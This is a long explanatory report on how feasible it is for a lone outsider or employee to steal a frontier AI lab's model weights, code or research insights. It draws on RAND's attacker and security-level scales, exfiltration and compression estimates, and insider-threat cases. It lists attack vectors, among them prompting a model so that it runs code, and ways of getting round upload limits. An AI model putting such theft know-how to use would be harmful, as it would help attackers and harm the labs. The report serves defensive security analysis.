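# How feasible is it for a lone attacker to steal a frontier AI lab's model weights or code?

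## What could be taken, and who counts as a lone attacker

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are companies that train models among the most capable of their time. Much of their value lies in information, which a thief can copy without removing the original. This information takes three main forms. Model weights are the learned numbers that hold a trained model's abilities. Source code is the programs a lab writes to train, serve and test its models. Algorithmic insights are the unpublished techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train.

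A lone attacker is one person, inside or outside the company, who acts without a team or state support. Discussion of the theft of model weights or code often centres on governments and their intelligence services. Much of the vocabulary for assessing what a lone attacker could do comes from RAND, a US policy research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, including senior staff of frontier labs, and set out a scale of attackers with a matching scale of defences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scales to research knowledge.

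### Model weights

Training a model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well. The finished weights are stored in one or more files, which cost more to produce than any other file in a lab. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that the cost per model was rising through $100 million and $1 billion towards $10 billion.

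A thief pays none of this. According to RAND, someone who holds the weights needs only two more things to use them: hardware to run the model and the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. In 2024 the hardware cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and an attacker might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The stolen copy also runs without the lab's monitoring and restrictions, and the lab can't cut off access to it the way it can suspend a customer who misuses its service.

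Labs rarely publish the size of their closed models, so the best guide to the hardware a thief would need is an open model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, whose weights anyone may download, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), of which 104 billion are active for any one token. The download is about 1.56 terabytes. The chipmaker AMD ran it on eight of its accelerators, the specialised processors that AI work needs. Moonshot recommends 64 or more, according to the hosting company Spheron, but AMD was only trying to get the model working, not to reach top speed. Vast.ai rents out the same class of hardware on demand. It has a service to sell, but its estimate that one eight-processor server is enough agrees with AMD's test. One person with some money could therefore run a stolen frontier model on rented processors, though not on a home computer, and would need no accelerators just to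 publish the file.

The large size of the weights can help protect them, but only if the lab limits or monitors outgoing data. RAND assumes that a file this large makes copying easier to notice or prevent, and one of its suggested safeguards caps the data leaving a weight server at 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, transferring 1.56 terabytes would take about 445 years. Without a cap, it would take about three and a half hours over an ordinary one-gigabit connection.

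RAND also warns that a thief may need to take much less data than the full file. A copy that keeps only four bits of each weight still performs well (Kimi K3 already comes in roughly that form). In a mixture-of-experts model, where different parts of the network handle different inputs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND advises assuming that the part worth stealing is at most a tenth of the full size.

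A lab uses its model weights all the time, though in principle they can stay on a few well-guarded servers. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights are used: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that a separate organisation runs for itself. Most of this work does not require anyone to read the whole file. A researcher can do a great deal by sending inputs and receiving outputs, without being able to copy the model.

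The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks. RAND's benchmark for defence against insiders allows 100 people to run arbitrary code on the weights through a channel with limited output, 50 to work on them directly in an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. These figures are recommendations and do not describe what any lab does.

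### Source code

Code is harder to contain than weights because people work on it all day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is found on developers' hard drives and in documentation and collaboration tools, so it is spread across many machines and accounts. It is also small. In their example, a complete training pipeline runs to tens of thousands of lines. Fifty thousand lines of forty characters each make two megabytes, roughly a millionth of the Kimi K3 download. With outgoing data capped at 400 kilobytes an hour, an attacker would need centuries to copy out the weights but only five hours to copy out that code.

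Someone who steals training code gets instructions for making a model, but not the model itself. To make one, they would still need the training data, engineers who understand the system, and an enormous amount of computing. RAND estimates that GPT-4 required thousands of GPU-years, equivalent to thousands of processors running for a year. No individual can pay for that, so a lone thief who wants to profit from the code has to pass it to a company or government that can.

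Stolen code can also help an attacker steal the weights, a use that requires no training run. Some of a lab's software controls access to the weights, and anyone who reads the code and configuration files that affect security may learn how the lab protects its models. RAND lists these files among the things a lab should guard most closely. It would therefore be a mistake to rank code and weights only by what a buyer would pay for each.

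### Algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. They leave out the weights, the raw data and anything already public. What remains falls into three groups according to when a lab applies it:

- before and during training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data;
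- after training, such as a method of tuning a finished model with human feedback;
- when the model is in use, such as a trick that makes it answer faster or more cheaply.

Insights overlap with code, since a training recipe may exist as a program, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who devised it, and a thief needs only one of the three. A small research team may be the only people who know an insight, but many techniques have to reach engineers, infrastructure staff and sometimes managers before the lab can use them. Some insights are large systems that nobody could memorize, while others fit into a few sentences. The paper reports no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Its example is the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture used in today's language models. Participants in the paper's workshop thought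 that such a compact idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Such ideas can be very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A developer who acquired a full year of that progress at once could reach the same result with about a third of the computing. Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats* reports Amodei as saying that some individual secrets are worth $100 million and amount to a few lines of code. His company was asking the US government for help with security at the time, so the dollar figure is an interested party's estimate. The claim about the length of the code is easier to accept because it agrees with what participants said at the RAND workshop.

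The two RAND studies together distinguish stealing a model from stealing an insight. A thief who takes the weights can use one model immediately, while a thief who takes an insight can improve every model they train from then on, provided they can train models at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. A thief who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but a large advantage in building each later one. That advantage is temporary, since another lab may find the same insight independently, and some insights keep their value for only weeks.

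A lone thief could easily carry away an idea but would seem to have little use for it without computing, data and skill. The exception is techniques used after training, which are often cheap to apply. The authors think small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen models that are already free to download. A thief without any equipment could also sell an idea or give it away. One person could therefore rarely build a frontier model from stolen ideas, but how much harm the loss might do is an open question.

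### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity (OC), a rough measure of the people, time, money and prior access behind one operation. Each class has a security level (SL) with the same number, which is the level of defence that should stop attackers in that class.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
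| OC1: amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most such attempts |
| OC3: crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely to stop syndicates and insiders |
| OC4: standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely to stop most of these |
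| OC5: top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly stop most of these |

The wording becomes more cautious towards the bottom of the table. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5. A lab may also have different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its insights, because it expects attackers to target the weights.

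An OC2 operation has ten times the budget of an OC1 operation but is still the work of one person, while OC3 assumes a team of ten with a hundred times the budget of OC2. RAND describes these classes as thresholds along a continuum, so a real attacker may fall between them. For example, a gifted hacker who worked alone on one company for a year would have more time than OC2 allows but none of the colleagues that OC3 assumes. The scale is least helpful for assessing lone attackers who fall in this gap between OC2 and OC3.

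### Three kinds of lone attacker

"Lone attacker" covers three quite different kinds of people. One is the amateur outsider (OC1), who has limited knowledge of information security, a few days to spend, no tools already set up and no access to the company. RAND also includes experienced hackers in this category when they try the same attack on thousands of targets to see where it works.

The professional outsider (OC2) is broadly capable in information security and can spend several weeks on an attack. This person already has the servers and software needed for an intrusion but has no access to the target. The description fits many individual professional hackers. It also fits some criminal groups when the target is a low priority, so OC2 measures the effort behind an attack more than the number of attackers.

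The insider is an employee or contractor who already has some access. RAND places insiders in OC3, alongside famous criminal groups and industrial spies, but says they have much less money and expertise than the others in that class. A disgruntled researcher does not have ten hackers and a million dollars, but does have a position inside the organisation. RAND's example is a senior member of the research team.

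Insiders and syndicates are grouped together because robust protection against each takes about the same investment. The two sets of measures only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both. The label OC3 therefore reflects how much a lab must invest to stop an insider, and does not imply that a lone employee is as skilled as a criminal gang.

SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND names them as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A lab could therefore fully meet SL2, have good reason to expect that it will stop most professional outsiders, and still lack adequate protection against theft by one of its own engineers.

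Insiders also differ in what they can already access. One might be among the 20 people who may copy the weights under RAND's benchmark, another a contractor who can read part of the code, and another a manager who has seen a slide about the next training method. The threat from an insider therefore depends mainly on which of the three assets their job already gives them access to, rather than on how capable they are, as it does for an outsider.

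An outsider can gain an insider's access during an attack. They may obtain an employee's login through social engineering, which means deceiving a person to get access, and the lab's systems then treat them as a member of staff. RAND makes use of this overlap between outsiders and insiders, because measures that restrain real insiders also restrain intruders who pose as them or take over their devices.

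A lone insider also differs from a recruited one. An employee who copies files on a foreign agency's instructions is part of that agency's operation, not a lone attacker. But RAND points out that recruiters often conceal who they are and tailor a story to the employee's beliefs, so even the employee may be wrong about which of the two they are. Theft is also different from a leak, in which someone releases material that the lab had given them, though published accounts often use the words interchangeably.

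### Where opinions divide

The published assessments contain three views of what one person could do. The first is that an outsider working alone will rarely reach the weights. This view rests mainly on feasibility scores that RAND drew up with its experts. The second is that one employee is enough, because a job at the lab provides access that an outsider would need skill and money to gain. The third is that code and research ideas are much easier to take than weights, a view supported mainly by the study of algorithmic insights.

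A person could hold all three views at once, since they concern different attackers and different assets. Their supporters disagree about whether the size of the weights and the limits on copying hinder staff as well as outsiders, and about how much of an insider's access an outsider can get with a stolen login. They also disagree about whether the theft of an idea by one person with no data centre to try it in is as serious as the theft of a model that anyone with a rented server can run.

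## The view that an outsider working alone will rarely reach the weights

To steal a frontier lab's weights, an outsider has to get into the company's network, gain enough permissions to reach the machines that hold the weights, obtain a readable copy and move it out before anyone stops the transfer. A failure at any of these steps can end the attempt. People who doubt that one outsider can do all this also point out that a lab can keep its weights on a few servers, behind software that never releases the file. They add that transferring a file of a terabyte or more is slow and easy to notice.

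The main published evidence for this view is a table of expert estimates in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND made the table to help labs choose their defences and did not calculate anyone's chance of completing a theft. Estimating that chance from the table requires further assumptions about how the steps of a theft combine.

### How RAND judged feasibility

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff of frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Twelve were information security specialists, half from government and half from industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs and two specialists in insider threats.

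From these interviews and the literature, RAND's researchers compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, each of them one kind of step that brings an attacker closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts knew of cases that had never become public. The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

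- running unauthorised code, usually through a software flaw;
- taking over existing logins and passwords;
- undermining the system that controls access;
- getting round the main defences, for example through a less protected copy;
- attacks specific to AI, such as prompting a model so that it runs code;
- unusual ways of reaching data or networks, such as wiretaps;
- physical access to machines;
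- attacks through suppliers;
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or placing someone in a job.

The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each point covers 20 percentage points, so a 1 means a chance of up to 20% and a 5 means more than 80%. RAND showed the experts its provisional scores, collected their objections and held workshops where they could argue with each other. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. RAND therefore calls the final scores a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than a mathematical average. It set aside an expert's view only where known cases contradicted it.

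Each score in this table is for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security (SL1). An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. The score also depends on whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to accept the cost and risk. Armed break-ins therefore score low partly because most hackers would not attempt them. A lone attacker who didn't care about going to prison might do better than the score suggests.

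### The scores for one person

The table below shows how many of the 38 vectors received each score. The amateur and the professional outsider are the two classes that describe one person without access. The last column is for comparison.

| Score | Chance of success | Amateur (OC1) | Professional outsider (OC2) | Crime syndicate or insider (OC3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% | 28 | 23 | 9 |
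| 2 | 20–40% | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 40–60% | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 60–80% | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| 5 | Over 80% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A professional working alone has a roughly even chance or better with only five of the 38 vectors. Social engineering and attacks on unpatched software score 4. Using exposed login details, extending access the attacker already has, and prompting a model to run code score 3.

The 23 vectors with the lowest score include every form of human intelligence, all but one of the physical attacks and every way of undermining the access control system. They also include distillation and model extraction (working out the weights from the model's answers), which copy a model without accessing the weights file. One person can therefore quite plausibly get a foothold in an average company, but has few good options if the easy ways in are closed.

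The difference between one person and a team is large. Finding and exploiting a zero-day scores 2 for the lone professional and 4 for the OC3 class. But RAND scored each class by its most capable member for each attack, so the OC3 scores don't describe any single syndicate, let alone a single employee.

Experts disagreed less about the weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) than about states. They also disagreed relatively little about ordinary digital attacks, which include four of the lone professional's five best options. The fifth, prompts that run code, is specific to AI, and most experts agreed that its feasibility was very uncertain. Opinions varied far more about physical attacks, suppliers and human intelligence. The scores that matter most for a lone outsider are therefore among the least disputed in the table, but they are expert judgments that RAND did not test on a real company.

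RAND also gives three reasons its scores may be too low. Security experts don't know every method of attack, the public learns of only some attacks, and new tools make old methods available to more people. The first two reasons apply mainly to states, but the third applies to individuals, and the scores date from 2024. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, that can find and exploit zero-days autonomously, the kind of skill that separated one professional from a team of ten in RAND's estimates.

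### What follows for a better defended lab

RAND published no scores for targets above SL1, so there is no figure for a lone professional's chance against a lab at SL2 or SL3. The way RAND built the levels makes clear that this chance falls as the level rises. RAND generally put the defence against a vector at the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that vector. By that rule, a lab at SL1 has to address 10 of the 38 vectors, a lab at SL2 15 and a lab at SL3 29. The five that SL2 adds are zero-days, flaws in machine learning software and three routes through suppliers.

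SL2 also strengthens the defences against the lone professional's two best options. In RAND's benchmark, the lab installs security updates on personal devices within a week and on production systems within three weeks. Staff need a hardware security key for sensitive work, so tricking them into revealing a password isn't enough. The security team also sends employees fake phishing emails to find out who needs more training.

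In its 2026 study of research secrets, RAND wrote that measures at the lower levels match practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". If they are, the 2024 scores overstate what one outsider could do to a frontier lab. RAND wrote only "might", however, and its benchmarks don't show which controls a lab actually has. A frontier lab is also likely to attract many more attempts than an average company.

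### Several steps in a row

RAND expects SL1 to stop most amateurs, but it also gives them a roughly even chance of succeeding with three attack vectors against a company at that level. These judgements are compatible because an attacker who succeeds at one step has not yet stolen the weights.

If a theft takes five independent steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. The result depends heavily on the figure for each step. At 80% a step, the attacker succeeds 33% of the time, and at 30% a step, about once in 400 attempts. A theft with fewer steps is also much more likely to succeed. One with three steps that score 4, 3 and 2 on RAND's scale would succeed between 5% and 19% of the time.

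RAND does not multiply its scores in this way, and doing so counts some of the same difficulties twice. When the experts judged a vector, they were supposed to consider whether the attacker could carry out the other attacks it depends on. The steps are also linked, since an attacker who obtains an administrator's login may pass several barriers at once. In the extreme case, where anyone who manages the first step also manages the rest, five steps at 50% succeed together 50% of the time. The true figure for such a chain would lie between 3.1% and 50%.

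RAND points out that different kinds of attack can offer separate paths to the weights. The lab has to close all of them, because an attacker needs only one complete path. A lab with excellent protection on its main servers may still lose the model because someone left a second copy in a less secure place.

### Many attempts

Even if 3.1% is right for one attempt, the lab's overall risk depends on how many attempts are made. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.969^100, or about 4%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%. With 22 attempts, the chance of a theft is about 50%.

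Any particular lone outsider can thus be unlikely to succeed even if some lone outsider probably will. RAND makes the same point in the notes on its scores, which apply to single operations. Someone assessing a particular suspect needs the probability that one attacker succeeds, while a lab's security team needs the probability that any attacker does.

The 96% figure, however, assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts on the same lab are not, because they all meet the same defences. Part of the uncertainty in RAND's scores is about whether the target has the weakness at all, and that does not change from one attacker to the next. If 3.1% of labs had a gap that any competent attacker could use, and the rest had none, a single attempt on a randomly chosen lab would succeed 3.1% of the time. A hundred attempts on that lab would also have only a 3.1% chance of at least one success,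 because if there were no gap for the first attacker to use, there would be none for the others.

Many attackers also use the same public tools and try the same known flaws, so each further attempt may add little to the overall chance of a theft. A failed attempt can alert the security team, which then closes the gap before anyone else finds it. If a hundred attempts amount to only ten independent chances, the probability of at least one theft falls from 96% to 27%.

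Other links between attempts help the attackers. Someone who fails may learn from it and return, or publish a flaw that others can use. A lab also keeps changing its systems, and each change may create a flaw that earlier attackers could not have found. No one has published figures on how many serious attempts the labs face or how similar those attempts are, so the arithmetic gives a wide range for the lab's risk and no best estimate. No theft of a frontier lab's weights by an outsider has been publicly confirmed, which is some evidence against the top of that range, but only to the extent that such thefts would become known.

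### Few copies and restricted interfaces

The argument from the chain of steps applies to any valuable data. Weights are also easier to protect than research ideas because a lab can keep them in a few places.

RAND's benchmarks confine the weights more tightly as the security level rises. At SL2, the weights may exist only on servers, not laptops, and must be encrypted when stored. Researchers may copy them to another server if the same rules apply there. At SL3, the lab keeps them in a small number of centrally managed locations, on machines that aren't used for less secure work, and employees can't freely make more copies.

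SL3 also removes direct read access to the weights, even for authorised staff, who can work with the model only through software that the security team has checked. That software has to prevent gradual extraction as well as obvious copying. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight on request, which looks harmless but would let someone collect all the weights by calling it repeatedly.

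This arrangement is particularly effective against an outsider with a stolen login. If the login's owner can't copy the weights, the intruder can't either without also attacking the system itself. RAND also thinks restricted interfaces would ease its experts' dispute about how many people should have access, since the number matters less when most of those people can't take anything away.

Targeting an unreleased model would probably not help the attacker. Delaney and colleagues think that a model in internal use is likely no easier for outsiders to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. This is a judgement rather than a research finding, and it appears in a footnote explaining why their guide leaves outsiders aside. Their view fits RAND's assumption that a model on public sale has to be online almost all the time, which limits how far the lab can isolate it.

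A weakness in this part of the case is that it relies on measures labs may not have taken. In 2024, RAND listed the central ones as urgent priorities: bringing all copies together on a limited number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces against copying. It thought labs could do most of this within about a year but had not yet done so comprehensively. Many of its experts also strongly supported confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it, but in mid-2024 that technology was not ready for everyday use with frontier models.

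### The time needed to move a large file

An outsider who reaches a readable copy of the weights still has to get it out, normally over the lab's own network. If the lab limits how fast data can leave, a large file takes a long time to transfer. At a cap of one megabit (one million bits) a second, one terabyte (eight trillion bits) takes about 93 days.

A limit of one megabit a second is not severe, since it lets out data more than a thousand times faster than RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour.

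The delay protects the lab only if someone is monitoring outgoing data. If the security team has a 5% chance each day of noticing the transfer, a thief who needs 93 days will finish undetected less than 1% of the time. With a 1% daily chance, the figure is 39%, and with a 0.1% chance, it is 91%. A cap and a monitoring system therefore protect the weights much better together than either would alone. Anthropic described this combination in May 2025, when it introduced "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. Unusual traffic can trigger a block, and the company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would find it very hard to finish before being detected.

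RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits on outgoing data. Some thought they were extremely useful and that a lab could introduce them without much harm to legitimate work. Others said they don't work and would severely obstruct the people who need the model. Part of the difficulty is that a lab has to send data out to serve its customers. A service that produces only text can manage with a low cap, but one that also produces images, speech and video needs a much higher one.

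RAND's benchmark for SL2, the level meant to stop a lone professional, contains no cap on outgoing data. Hardware-enforced limits first appear at SL4, which is meant for attacks by states. A lab could therefore have all the recommended protection against a lone outsider without the large size of its weights making them any harder to steal.

### The compression objection

The size argument also assumes that the thief must move the file uncompressed. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an attacker could compress the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, and that this could shorten a transfer from months to days.

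The effect on the lab's position depends on the cap. For a file of one terabyte, the times are as follows.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full size | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 18 years | 2.9 years |

If uploads are capped at a megabit a second and the lab has a 5% chance each day of noticing, compressing the weights 16-fold raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from under 1% to about 74%. Under RAND's much lower cap, the thief would need almost three years of continuous copying even after a 100-fold reduction. The objection is therefore strong only against loose limits, and Brown and colleagues themselves count strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

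Their main tests used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, the large open model, has 2.8 trillion. The smaller test model was compressed 16-fold with little loss of quality. The larger one lost noticeably more, though the team also spent less effort on restoring it. The higher ratios rest on signs that big models compress better, but the team did not fully test how well such a model would still work. The ratios are also measured from weights stored at sixteen bits each. If a lab already stores them at four bits, as is roughly the case for Kimi K3, compressing them to the same final size would be a reduction of only 4 to 25 times.

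Above all, the study assumes that the attacker has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights, and few lone outsiders would get that far. It also assumes that the attacker is a group with the resources to stay hidden for a long time, and that the lab has only a 0.1% chance of noticing each day. Compression makes the last step of the attack easier, but not the earlier ones.

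Brown and colleagues tested three defences that change the weights. In one, they trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, which made the compressed copy only 3% to 10% larger. In another, they altered the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's behaviour, so that parts taken at different times would not fit together. They found that an attacker could undo much of this protection.

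The most promising of the three was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer of the model and survived further training, but the team did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but if the stolen model later appears in public, the lab can use the mark to identify which server the copy came from. That would help the lab find the security gap, but not necessarily the person who exploited it.

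## The view that one employee is enough

People who worry most about a lone employee argue that the hardest steps of a theft are obtaining a working login, finding out where the lab keeps its valuable files, and looking for them without attracting attention. Unlike an outsider, an employee can do most of this soon after starting work, because the company issues the login, colleagues explain where things are, and opening research documents is part of the job.

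An employee can have a much better chance than an outsider because the job lets them skip some steps of the theft. An outsider who faces five independent steps, with a 50% chance of success at each, completes the theft 3.1% of the time. An equally skilled employee whose job takes care of three of those steps succeeds 25% of the time, eight times as often. The advantage is smaller if the job covers only the first step, as it would for most office staff.

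*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a lab may protect its public service well but leave its weight storage and internal code comparatively exposed.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that labs should make a significant effort to reduce it. This agreement doesn't show how likely one employee is to steal a model. RAND didn't score feasibility separately for insiders. It attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm, such as staff who make mistakes or have poor security habits, and those people mostly help outsiders get in.

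### How an employee comes to steal

Some employees act alone for private reasons. They may want material that would help them in a new job or their own company, or they may want to hurt an employer they resent. A Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished in October 2026 describes frequent moves between AI companies as another route for leaks, and xAI has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, alleging such a leak. An employee with a private motive is fully a lone attacker because nobody else needs to know the plan, so investigators have no messages or payments to intercept.

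Ideology can also lead an employee to act alone. RAND mentions that a recruiter could exploit the belief that the company should be more open, or that AI progress should be slower. An employee with either belief could also act without being recruited. Someone who wants openness could publish the weights, which would require neither a buyer nor the hardware to run them. Someone who wants slower progress has less reason to publish them, because that would spread the technology, but might still take internal documents to expose the company.

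Bribing an employee brings a second person into the theft. In 2022 a court found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had received hundreds of thousands of dollars for private information about users who criticised the kingdom. A lone professional on RAND's scale has a budget of up to $10,000 and couldn't afford a bribe as large as Abouammo's. The payer can also disguise a bribe, for example as a fee for trying out a new product, so the employee may not realise at first what they are being paid for.

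Some of OpenAI's training sessions also warn about seduction, according to the Journal's article. The company tells staff how a spy agency sent one woman, then another, then a young man to the hotel room of a US diplomat in Russia. In another training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about their work. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings about outsiders who want company secrets. The article reports no case in which a lab employee gave up secrets to a lover or a false friend.

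Extortion can mean two different crimes. An attacker may threaten an employee into helping them get access to the material, or may steal it first and then demand a ransom from the company for not releasing it. The prospect of a ransom could give someone a reason to steal code or ideas they have no means of using.

RAND discusses only threats against employees. States have the most leverage, since they can imprison people or their relatives, but RAND notes that even a minor criminal can learn where someone lives and threaten violence. An attacker can also create leverage by persuading an employee to break a small rule and then threatening to report them. RAND's examples are accusations that Russia threatened the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers and reports that China coerced exiles. In the Journal's article, Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, warns that spies may look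 for personal secrets to use for blackmail, but he gives no example.

Neither source documents a case in which a frontier lab employee stole under threat or a frontier lab received a ransom demand for stolen weights or code. This is weak evidence that such cases don't exist, because both the employee and the company would have reasons to keep quiet.

An attacker may also place someone in the company through its normal hiring. RAND describes organisations that train people to become strong candidates for sensitive jobs. This is expensive, but the same agent can apply to many companies because they look for similar qualifications. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that North Korean operatives have obtained IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated images. These are state operations, but a qualified engineer acting alone could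 also apply for a job in order to steal. Checking the engineer's name and CV would reveal nothing wrong, because both are real.

RAND gave its lowest feasibility score to a lone professional outsider using bribery, extortion or the placement of an agent on staff. The view that one employee is enough therefore applies mainly to employees who decide on their own to steal. Outsiders who recruit or coerce staff are more likely to have an organisation's backing.

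### What the defences remove

Restricting access leaves fewer people able to steal the weights. Suppose that each year one employee in a thousand would steal them if able to. If 1,000 people have the necessary access, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 63%. With 100 people it is about 10%, and with 20 it is 2%. That rate is only an assumption, but the comparison shows why some of RAND's experts wanted the number in the low tens. A short list also makes each person on it a more attractive target for bribery and threats. RAND's benchmarks include personal protection for people who handle sensitive material, but only at SL5.

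Requiring a second person's approval prevents an employee from acting alone. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must consent to every authorised copy of the full weights, and at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. A dishonest employee then has to find an accomplice, deceive a colleague or get control of a colleague's account. SL4 adds a delay, for example 24 hours, before a change to the software that guards the weights can take effect, giving other staff time to see it and object. Approval rules work only if the second person examines the request.

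A lab can also grant access only for a particular task and a limited time. Otherwise, employees may keep permissions from earlier projects and, after several years, have far more access than their current job requires. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, nobody has permanent access to the weights, and only people with a concrete need can use the more flexible ways of working with them. A thief whose permission is about to expire has to act quickly or ask for more time, and someone else can then question the request.

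Limits on how much data each person can take out are also a much stronger defence against one insider than against a conspiracy. RAND suggests a limit of one gigabyte of results a month for each approved researcher who runs their own code on the weights. At that rate, one researcher would need 130 years to remove a file the size of Kimi K3, and 13 years to remove a tenth of it, which RAND advises treating as the part worth stealing. Fifty researchers working together could remove that tenth in about three months.

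Monitoring makes it harder to steal in secret. RAND recommends automated alerts for unusual behaviour, manual checks on a sample of activity, and telling staff that the company watches how they use the weights, so that they expect theft to be caught. It also suggests planting false copies of the weights that trigger an alarm when someone opens them, though many experts think such traps are ineffective.

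Monitoring employees is difficult because thieves are rare. If a company of 5,000 people had one thief, a system that flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest employees would flag about 50 honest people and probably the thief. Security staff would have to investigate everyone flagged without treating them as criminals.

Colleagues sometimes notice warning signs that software misses. According to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, in almost 40% of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking data. Training staff to report such signs may therefore help. But the figure implies that nobody had noticed anything in most of these cases, and it leaves out thieves who were never caught.

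### Objections

Critics can point out that most employees cannot read the weights. A lawyer or a product designer has a login and a reason to be in the building, but no access to the servers that store the weights. At SL3, even researchers who work with a model every day can't read its weights file directly. An employee without that access has done only part of the work an outsider would have to do, and still has to break into the company's systems and get a very large file out.

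This objection depends on how strong the lab's controls are, and SL2 does not cover insiders. The objection is also much weaker for ideas, since some can be learned from a glance at a screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. An employee who wants a model's abilities may not have to steal anything. Delaney and colleagues warn that people inside AI companies could use advanced internal models to carry out large-scale cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

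Employees are also easier to identify and punish than outsiders. The company knows their names and addresses and can record what they do on its systems. OpenAI says it traced a hidden recording device to an employee, Abdulrahman Alfozan. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (2026). A hacker in a country that won't extradite them faces a much lower risk of punishment.

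The risk of prison probably deters many people who would steal for money or a better job. It is less likely to stop someone who plans to leave the country, who believes the cause is worth a prison sentence, or who faces a threat that seems worse. It did not deter the former Google engineer whom a US court convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets. Once a thief has published the weights, a conviction cannot undo the release.

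The lack of known thefts is also some evidence against the idea that labs are full of employees who could easily take the weights and want to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. If 1,000 people at a single lab had been able to take the weights for three years, and one in a thousand had been willing to each year, the chance of no theft would have been only about 5%. Either fewer people had access, fewer were willing, or some thefts have remained secret, and the public record doesn't show which.

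Another complaint is that strict controls slow research. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) gives users full access to the weights. That software is incompatible with SL3, so a lab that adopted the benchmark would have to replace it or move the work to an isolated network. Security reviews can also delay sensitive tasks significantly. Of the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

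The restrictions would hardly affect someone who only sends questions to a model and reads the answers, but they might rule out the normal methods of a researcher who examines its internal workings. Until a restricted interface exists for a given kind of research, the lab has to accept either slower work or more people who could take the file.

### Vetting and the position of foreign staff

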